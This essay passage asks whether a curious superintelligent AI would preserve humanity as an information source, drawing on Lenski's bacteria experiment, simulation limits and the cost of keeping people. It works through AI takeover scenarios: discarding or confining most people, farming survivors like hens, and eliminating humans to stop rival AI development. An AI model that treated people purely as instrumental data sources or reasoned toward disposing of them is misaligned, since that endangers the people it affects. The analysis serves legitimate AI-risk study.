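Hughes and colleagues use a research laboratory's papers as their example of a culture. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but reading earlier papers makes later ones easier to predict. By contrast, an alien that already knew all about aircraft might understand a series of human designs without finding any of them new. A superintelligence might likewise have worked out humanity's future physics before humans did. It would probably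 find human songs, slang and feuds harder to predict, because these depend more on accidents.

A source can also be open-ended for only a limited time. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an AI agent that trained on a huge range of simulated tasks. It kept acquiring new skills, but the novelty started to level off after about a month of training. A culture might seem open-ended to someone who watched it for a lifetime, but not to an AI that watched it for a million years.

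Even the drifting soil passes both tests if the family measure their errors in predicting its level. If they stopped watching, the variance of their prediction error would grow by 1 for every year they looked ahead, so the soil is novel. Each new crop would improve their predictions for any given later year, so the soil is also learnable. But they would only ever learn its current level. If they wanted to predict how much the soil typically changes in a year, they would soon have nothing more to learn. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which errors count, so whether a source is open-ended depends partly on what the observer wants to know.

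### Lenski's evolving bacteria

On 24 February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day since, apart from some interruptions, someone has moved 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid, where a little glucose lets it grow a hundredfold. This growth takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) discusses how the experiment grew from Lenski's original plan to run it for 2,000 generations, or a little less than a year.

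The researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as a reference strain and comparing their growth rates. *The stagnation paradox* points out that greater fitness in this sense does not mean that a newer strain grows faster when it is alone in a flask.

Most of the improvement came early. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), the bacteria achieved nearly two-thirds of their total gain in the first 5,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether fitness was approaching a ceiling. They compared two formulas that earlier researchers had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

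- with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- without a ceiling: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095.

The first formula never exceeds 1.7007. The second is a power law with no limit, although each doubling of t eventually raises fitness by only about 7 per cent. The team ran more than 1,100 new competitions using bacteria from nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 1.3 per cent from the formula with a ceiling and 3.9 per cent from the power law. Fitness could still have a ceiling too far off to detect in these data.

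A source can keep improving while an observer learns little more from it. When researchers fitted the power law to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted later fitness. An agent interested only in average fitness could have stopped the experiment at generation 20,000 and lost very little information.

That agent would have missed the experiment's biggest surprise. The liquid contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't grow on citrate when oxygen is present, but after about 31,500 generations bacteria in one population began to do so, and by generation 75,000 no other population had. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski recalls thinking at the start that this might be easy for all the populations or impossible for any of them.

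Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. They introduced the mutation that first made citrate usable into the ancestor and 23 other strains from that population's history. The mutation seemed to make the ancestor about 1 per cent fitter, but early in the experiment, bacteria carrying it would have been outcompeted by those with more beneficial mutations. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and in five of those it reduced fitness by more than 20 per cent. Bacteria that could use citrate became likely to survive only after further mutations had made the ability beneficial again and competition from other improvements had slowed.

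An agent that judged the experiment by its fitness gains might have ended it just before the citrate mutation. According to the power law, fitness rose by about 13 per cent in the first 500 generations but by only 0.15 per cent in the 500 before the mutation. Leon and colleagues conclude that this slowdown helped the new ability persist.

Zachary Blount, of Lenski's team, studied how the bacteria had evolved the ability to use citrate by reviving frozen samples and restarting evolution from different points in the population's history. The team therefore did not need to keep the earlier populations growing. Citrate use rarely evolved again, and never from samples taken before generation 20,000. Frozen bacteria are a much better substitute for the original population than a written record, because they can continue evolving. But they provide only a starting point, and someone still has to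 grow the next generations.

The experiment is still running, now led by Jeffrey Barrick. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* (2026) describes other surprises, including populations with unusually high mutation rates and two lineages that have coexisted in one flask for tens of thousands of generations. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* reports that the experiment returned to Michigan State after 7,000 generations in Texas and restarted on 10 September 2025, at generation 82,000.

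The bacteria's DNA seems to have kept supplying new information throughout the period researchers have observed. Mutations accumulate, so an old sample predicts later ones less and less well, and a more recent sample predicts them better. Researchers may learn only about one flask from many of these changes, but from a few, such as the ability to use citrate, they learn something more general about how evolution works. A finite experiment can't show how long such discoveries will continue.

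### What a simulation can teach

A simulation might show what a changing source will do next, which a static record can't, but *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, a forum essay, argues that it would be a poor substitute for the source. The essay treats learning as compression, in which an agent finds patterns that let it describe the world more briefly. On this view, a simulation only unpacks patterns the agent already has, so the agent should value "non-simulated complexity", which is scarce in a universe that is mostly empty space. The essay concludes that almost any superintelligence would preserve humanity as a rich source of this complexity. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might learn something from people that it could use against a rival AI.

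One reader objected, much as Mowshowitz did to Musk, that something else, such as a carefully designed chaotic machine, might be a better source of surprises for an AI than a flourishing society left mostly alone. The essay's author replied that interfering with people would contaminate the data. That is a reason for an AI not to interfere with the people it studies, but the reply doesn't explain why the AI would study people instead of the machine.

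The essay's example of a sterile simulation is a chess program playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that an observer with limited computing power can learn a great deal from self-play. The rules of chess and the training program are short, but after a long training run AlphaZero had acquired megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and strategy.

The essay is right that a simulation can't provide new facts about the original. Let W be the source, X the agent's data about it, and Y the output of a simulation that the agent builds from those data. The *data processing inequality* in information theory states that

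information in Y about W ≤ information in X about W.

Playing a million games of chess could teach an AI more about chess, but not which opening a particular person will choose tomorrow. A simulation could help the AI predict that opening only if its data about the person made the choice predictable.

### Computational irreducibility

A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps. The forum essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that human society is probably irreducible and that an AI therefore can't replace people with a model. It allows that a rough model may be good enough for routine purposes, but argues that a small, unpredictable innovation or cultural change could make it go wrong.

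Irreducibility means that something has to carry out the steps, but it doesn't have to be the original source. Rule 30, the cellular automaton whose output Finzi and colleagues' language models failed to predict, seems to be irreducible. Working out 1,000 rows by hand from one black square means filling in about a million squares, which would take nearly 12 days without a break at one square a second. A computer can carry out the same steps in a fraction of a second and get exactly the same pattern.

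To simulate people, a computer would need accurate rules, an accurate starting state and information about everything that affects them from outside. A computer that tracked every atom in a person would probably contain many more atoms than the person, so such a simulation might use more resources than the person does. But most questions don't require so much detail. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules, even though no shortcut predicts where each molecule will go.

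Irreducibility also doesn't make a result worth knowing, as the earlier objection about pi shows. (A formula can find a distant binary digit without the earlier ones, but the work still increases with the distance.) As far as anyone can tell, the known digits don't help to predict the next one, so computing another digit takes work but teaches the AI nothing beyond the digit itself.

The author replies that people are more complex than pi. This changes the argument, because people would then be worth studying for their learnable structure rather than their irreducibility. These are different properties, since Rule 30 seems irreducible but has almost no structure that the language models could learn.

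An AI also has a reason to keep people that doesn't apply to pi. It can stop computing pi, resume at any time and find the same digits. If it discarded humanity, it could continue human history only if it had stored enough to simulate people accurately or to restart them, as Lenski's team can restart frozen bacteria.

### Typical behaviour and actual history

Even a simulation with the right rules could produce a different history from the real one. In a *chaotic* process, a tiny error in the starting state grows until the prediction is useless. *AI Needs Us?* cites a calculation about snooker balls by the physicist Berry. A player would have to allow for the gravitational pull of someone standing beside the table to predict a ball's ninth collision, and for every particle in the universe to predict its 56th.

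Better measurements help little. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a million times more accurately extends a forecast by only 20 days.

A simulation of a chaotic process can still reproduce what usually happens. Finzi and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of moving air. An observer can't predict the model's exact state far ahead, but can learn how often each kind of state occurs. Similarly, a weather simulation that starts from slightly wrong conditions may predict rain on a day that turns out dry, yet produce the right number of wet days over many years.

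Lenski's experiment shows a similar difference. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues, 2015) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple random model of the experiment produces a power law similar to the one the real bacteria followed. But some events were hard to reproduce even with real bacteria. In the population that evolved to use citrate, a minority that couldn't use it survived for over 10,000 generations and then died out. To find out why, researchers restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier points, but the minority did not die out in any of them. Lenski suggests that variation in the water, or a mistake such as leaving soap in a flask, could have caused the extinction.

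An AI that wanted to know how societies like ours usually develop might prefer good simulations to the original, because it could run them thousands of times, while humanity provides only one history. If Lenski had kept only one flask, he would have had an 11 in 12 chance of never seeing bacteria use citrate. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* suggested that an AI could also run simulations physically, with real people living under artificial skies on thousands of planets. That would preserve people, but not the undisturbed humanity that Musk hopes an AI would want to watch.

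An AI that wanted to know what actual people would do next could find out only by letting them continue, not by simulating thousands of plausible histories.

### Checking a simulation against the original

Another commenter on *AI Needs Us?* accepted that an AI would need some real people to calibrate its simulations, but argued that it would no longer need them once the calibration succeeded. The essay's author doubted that the calibration could succeed. Another reply was that even if the simulation were possible, the AI would need the original to verify it.

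In *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*, Izutsu, Lake and colleagues (2024) tested a simulation in this way. Their program, STEPS, simulates bacteria that regrow after regular dilutions. The team used estimates from Lenski's experiment for how often useful mutations arise, how much they help and how quickly their benefits shrink as fitness rises. They then asked which daily dilution would make the bacteria adapt fastest.

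An earlier theory predicted that populations would adapt fastest with a daily dilution of about eightfold. Simulations in STEPS gave the same result when useful mutations were rare, but larger dilutions worked better when they were common, as they are in Lenski's bacteria. The researchers then grew 48 real populations for 150 days, diluting them 2-, 8-, 100- or 1,000-fold each day. Fitness rose more with the 100- and 1,000-fold dilutions than with the eightfold one, as STEPS had predicted for common mutations.

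STEPS was based on the assumption that changing the dilution would not change which traits helped the bacteria, but the real bacteria in the twofold treatment faced a different kind of selection. More runs of STEPS would not have revealed the mistake, because every run relied on the same assumption. STEPS also could not have predicted the use of citrate, because it represents the effects of mutations on fitness but not the chemicals that bacteria consume.

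An agent can do some of this checking without keeping the source, by building a simulation from part of its data and testing it on the rest. Researchers did this when they used the first 20,000 generations to predict later ones. But this tests the simulation only under conditions the data already cover. An agent that wanted to try new conditions, such as another dilution or a different form of government, would have more reason to test some predictions on the source itself.

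An agent that wants to track a drifting source also needs to repeat the calibration. Suppose the simulation depends on one quantity that changes with a step variance of 0.01 a year, and the agent has been measuring it annually with a noise variance of 1. The agent's error variance is about 0.1 after each measurement. If the agent stops measuring, the error variance doubles in about ten years and reaches 1 in about 90. The agent could therefore measure much less often and still have a fairly accurate simulation, but it would have to preserve the source between measurements.

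Once the source is gone, there are no further changes to track. An agent studying how bacteria or societies behave in general could keep using a simulation calibrated years earlier, as long as its questions stayed within the conditions it had tested. It could keep a small population for questions about other conditions, since Izutsu and colleagues used only 12 test tubes of bacteria per dilution to find the problem with the twofold treatment.

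## Weighing what is left against the cost of keeping the source

An agent that still has something to learn from a source must also ask what else it could do with the resources the source takes up. Leaving aside anything a record or simulation could supply, it should keep the source as long as

current information value + quasi-option value > opportunity cost.

The first term is the agent's expected gain if it commits to a plan now, and the second is the extra value of being able to change the plan later. For the family's old apple tree, when disease was spreading in the next county, the terms were 3 and 1.8, and their sum of 4.8 exceeded the cost of 4.

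### How the rate of decline decides the outcome

Suppose that a source's information value starts at a million times the yearly cost of keeping it, and that the agent knows exactly how this value will fall, so it gains nothing from leaving the decision open. If the value halves every ten years, it will fall to the level of the cost after about 200 years, because a million is roughly 2²⁰. If it instead falls as one over the square root of the years elapsed, it will take a trillion years to reach that level.

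The table adds two intermediate rates. The first column also names a case from earlier in which information value falls in roughly that way.

| How the value falls | Worth keeping for | If keeping it cost a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every ten years (choosing between a few hypotheses) | 200 years | 300 years |
| 1/years² (estimating a fixed quantity) | 1,000 years | 32,000 years |
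| 1/years (learning a fixed number of parameters) | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
| 1/√years (learning a smooth curve) | 1 trillion years | 1 billion billion years |

In about 5 billion years, when the Sun dies, a year of watching the square-root source would still be worth 14 times what it cost.

Early experience would not reliably show which curve a source was on. After 20 years, the value would be about 250,000 times the cost on the halving curve and 224,000 times on the square-root curve. After a century, it would be about 1,000 times the cost on the halving curve and 100,000 times on the square-root curve. The agent would lose nothing by being unsure at first, because it should keep either source for at least a century.

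These figures assume a constant cost. If the cost rose by 1 per cent a year because the agent kept finding better uses for the same resources, the halving source would be worth keeping for 174 years instead of 200, and the square-root source for about 1,040 years instead of a trillion. A cost that keeps growing by a fixed percentage will overtake any declining value fairly soon. But it can't grow like that indefinitely if the agent has limited matter and energy to put to better use.

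### What people and the Earth would cost

Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* from If Anyone Builds It.

| What the agent pays for | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
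|---|---|---|
| The energy 8 billion bodies use | 0.8 terawatts | 2 parts in a million billion |
| The energy people use today in fuel and electricity | about 20 terawatts | 5 parts in 100 trillion |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 4.5 parts in 10 billion |

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would therefore mean giving up over 200,000 times as much energy as people's bodies use. Feeding people from ordinary farms would take more energy than the figure in the first row, because crops capture very little of the light that falls on them, but an advanced AI could presumably make food more efficiently.

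Lost sunlight may not be the main drawback for an AI that preserves the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to maintain a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the collectors' infrared radiation would also cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The AI would also start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans as coolant and the planet's matter to build space probes. If it left these alone, its probes would set off later, and some galaxies would move out of reach before they arrived.

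Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. This would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more than keeping people in a shelter, but probably still less than a billionth, and keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a similar range of a trillionth to a billionth. These are rough guesses about a technology nobody has built, but even if they were a thousand times too low, the share would be at most a millionth.

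The same delay would matter far more to an impatient AI. One that valued each year 10 per cent less than the year before would lose about 0.9 per cent of the total value by waiting a month. Discounting doesn't affect the comparison if a source's drawbacks and lessons arrive in the same year, because both shrink equally. It counts against keeping people because the delay comes at the beginning and many lessons come much later.

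Competition could also make an AI lose a lot from a short delay. Christiano argues that if AIs were fighting one another, an AI that expanded a few days sooner might get a much larger share of the resources, even though the total would hardly change. Such an AI might discard people even though it expected to learn something valuable from them, because a rival would otherwise take the resources it needed to keep learning at all.

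People could also be a threat. Soares argues that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that dismantling people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent it. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. Even ten guards per person, each using 100 watts, would bring the total to 8.8 terawatts, less than half of what people use now. The threat therefore seems likely to matter most while an AI is still weak, which is also when it would have the most left to learn from people.

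### Whether the agent has something better to do

An AI doesn't have a reason to do something just because it would take few resources. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. An AI would spare 800 gigawatts for people only if it valued the result more than anything else it could do with that power. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

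This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system will protect people from an indifferent AI. But the agent in premise 1 is not indifferent to people, since it expects to learn from them. Its choice depends on whether it could learn more by using the same resources on something else.

Patel made this objection to Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that people are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Musk replied that a few more identical robots would add little. He based this on a broader claim that understanding the universe takes different kinds of intelligence as well as more of it. Patel then suggested that an AI could make a million varieties of robot and give them their own star systems, while humans stayed on Earth.

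That suggestion answers Musk's point about identical robots, but it also weakens Patel's first objection. If there is room for both the robots and the humans, the humans don't have to be more interesting than the robots.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, develops Patel's objection. It describes an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical, and they make car wheels, which are even more so. But the AI could rearrange people's atoms into something more symmetrical still, or turn their civilisation into factories for symmetrical objects. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would also fall far short of the maximum for an AI that values truth, whatever precise measure of truth it used.

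That is probably right, but an AI with plenty of resources works down its list of projects. It does the best one until doing more of it is worth less than starting on the second best, and so on until its resources run out. Keeping people therefore means giving up the last project that the AI would otherwise have fitted in, which may be worth much less than the first.

Yudkowsky has a reply to this too. If Arnault kept giving away $77 at a time, he would run out of money before he had done it three billion times, and there are far more things than that he could spend it on. Similarly, the Sun's output divides into about 2.2 billion shares the size of the Earth's. An AI that used only the Sun would leave the Earth its sunlight only if that were among its 2.2 billion best uses for a share. If a share had to cover only people's bodily needs, there would be about 480 trillion shares.

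There are certainly more possible projects than that, but a curious agent would learn much the same from many of them. Premise 2 applies to them as well as to people. Suppose an AI can watch a thousand sources at once and learns less from each over time. If it can still learn from only 900 sources, it should keep people even if they are the least interesting of the 900. If it can always design a new kind of mind that teaches it things earlier ones didn't, people may never again be among the thousand sources most worth watching.

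So the efficiency argument requires an AI to have either less energy than it can use or a practically endless supply of better things to study. The AI doesn't have to be short of energy today. Yudkowsky's Arnault argument requires only that the AI maximises something, but it also allows that the AI would spend resources on keeping people if it wanted to, and an AI that could still learn enough from them would want to. Nobody knows how many different kinds of mind an AI could design before they began to repeat one another.

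An AI that didn't maximise anything might not need the resources people use. Yudkowsky doubts developers would be content with such an AI, since one that tried harder would make them more money. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy. An AI satisfied with limited energy might also be satisfied with limited information. It would then have little reason to get rid of people, but its curiosity wouldn't do much to protect them either.

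### Keeping some instead of all

Keeping part of a source may be better than keeping all of it or discarding it, the two options considered so far. This is because an agent usually learns less from a second person than from the first, just as it learns less from a second year of study than from the first.

Suppose the value of the information an agent gets each year from a population is proportional to the square root of the population's size, and the yearly cost of keeping the population is proportional to its size. Suppose also that keeping all 8 billion people would provide information worth 100 units a year and cost the same amount.

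| People kept | Information value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 million | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| 2 billion | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Keeping everyone is no better than keeping nobody, and the best choice is to keep a quarter of the population. If the information later became only a tenth as valuable, the best number would fall to 20 million. The agent would therefore do better to let the population shrink as it learned more, rather than keep everyone until a certain date and then discard them all.

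The same calculation applies to a forest. If information value rises with the number of species, and that number grows as the fourth root of the area, an agent that would only just break even by keeping the whole forest should keep about 16 per cent of it.

Musk expects a curious AI to favour larger numbers of people. According to 虎嗅网's digest of his October interview, he said that a humanity living on many planets would have far more research value than a barren universe. That is surely true, but a curious AI could also compare it with a humanity living on one planet, or on one island. Among 80 million people, about 80 would still have any given condition that affects one person in a million, and studying 8 billion people instead would make an estimate of an average only ten times more precise.

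However, some things happen only in large groups. Ten thousand people can't show an observer how a city of ten million governs itself, or how an idea spreads across continents. The square-root rule would be misleading if most of what the agent wants to know appears only above a certain population size. In that case, the agent should keep at least that many people or none.

Keeping a small group alive would take very few resources. The bodies of ten thousand people use one megawatt, which a single large wind turbine can supply when the wind is blowing. The group would also preserve some of the quasi-option value, because it could grow again. At 1 per cent a year, ten thousand people would become 8 billion in about 1,400 years, though they would have lost many of today's languages, customs and rare genes. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a tiny motive to keep people alive might boil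 the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter. That might be enough for an AI that wanted to know how human bodies and minds work, but it would not be enough for one that wanted to see how humanity would have developed on its own.

### How the agent would treat people it kept

An agent that keeps people for information has a reason to keep them in whatever conditions produce the most information for the resources used, which might not be conditions anyone would choose. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to how people treat hens. Hens are the most efficient source of eggs people have found, so people keep them in cramped factory farms and breed them to lay faster. An AI that valued something about people might likewise house them using as few resources as it could, clone the most suitable ones and control who had children. Farmers improve the lives of their hens mainly because other people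 care about hens as well as eggs.

Mowshowitz similarly asks whether the survivors would have a good time if an AI rearranged humanity to be as interesting as possible. A peaceful and prosperous society might teach the AI less than one in constant upheaval. Alexander's idea of keeping half the population miserable as a control group follows from the same logic.

Limiting the resources used to keep people also works against their welfare. As they became less informative, the agent could still justify keeping them if doing so took fewer resources. It might then give them smaller quarters, simpler food and less freedom instead of discarding them.

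However, an observer who studies captives learns mostly about captivity, so an agent that wants to know what free people will do has to leave them free. But if it left them alone only to avoid disturbing the results, it would also leave them alone during a famine or a war, since it could learn as much from a civilisation's fall as from its rise.

Musk himself draws a comparison with chimpanzees, telling Patel that people could exterminate them but have set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. He planned to tell Grok, his company's AI model, "that's your daddy". This appeals to loyalty or affection, both of which premise 1 excludes. It suggests that Musk doesn't expect curiosity alone to bring about the future he wants.

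### Does discarding dominate?

Discarding a source dominates keeping it only if the agent is certain that nothing it could learn only from the source would justify the resources needed to keep it. A family could be certain of this if they care only about which years bring heavy crops and already know the answer. Even an agent that has studied a lake, a forest or a society thoroughly could not easily be certain, because each might respond to something new in a way that no record contains, so discarding these sources doesn't dominate keeping them.

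Whether keeping the source is better on average depends on how often useful surprises occur and how much they are worth. Suppose that energy is all the agent gives up by keeping people, and that every unit is equally valuable to it. Suppose also that a surprise from people is worth a billionth of what the agent can do with a year of the Sun's output, and that no substitute could have supplied it. One such surprise every 480,000 years would make up for the energy that people's bodies use. Making up for all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take one about every two years.

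A lasting discovery would justify giving up much more. If it made the agent a billionth more productive every year for a billion years, it would be worth a year of the Sun's output. One such discovery every 2 billion years would then justify giving up even the sunlight that reaches the Earth, provided the agent cared about the distant future as much as the present.

Discarding people is therefore likely to be better on average for an agent that is impatient, is racing rivals, can always get more information from new sources with the same resources, or has only a few questions about people and has nearly settled them. A patient agent without rivals would probably do better to keep people if they continued to produce useful surprises, even at a very low rate, and its other sources were also running out. It might still decide that a few thousand people were enough.
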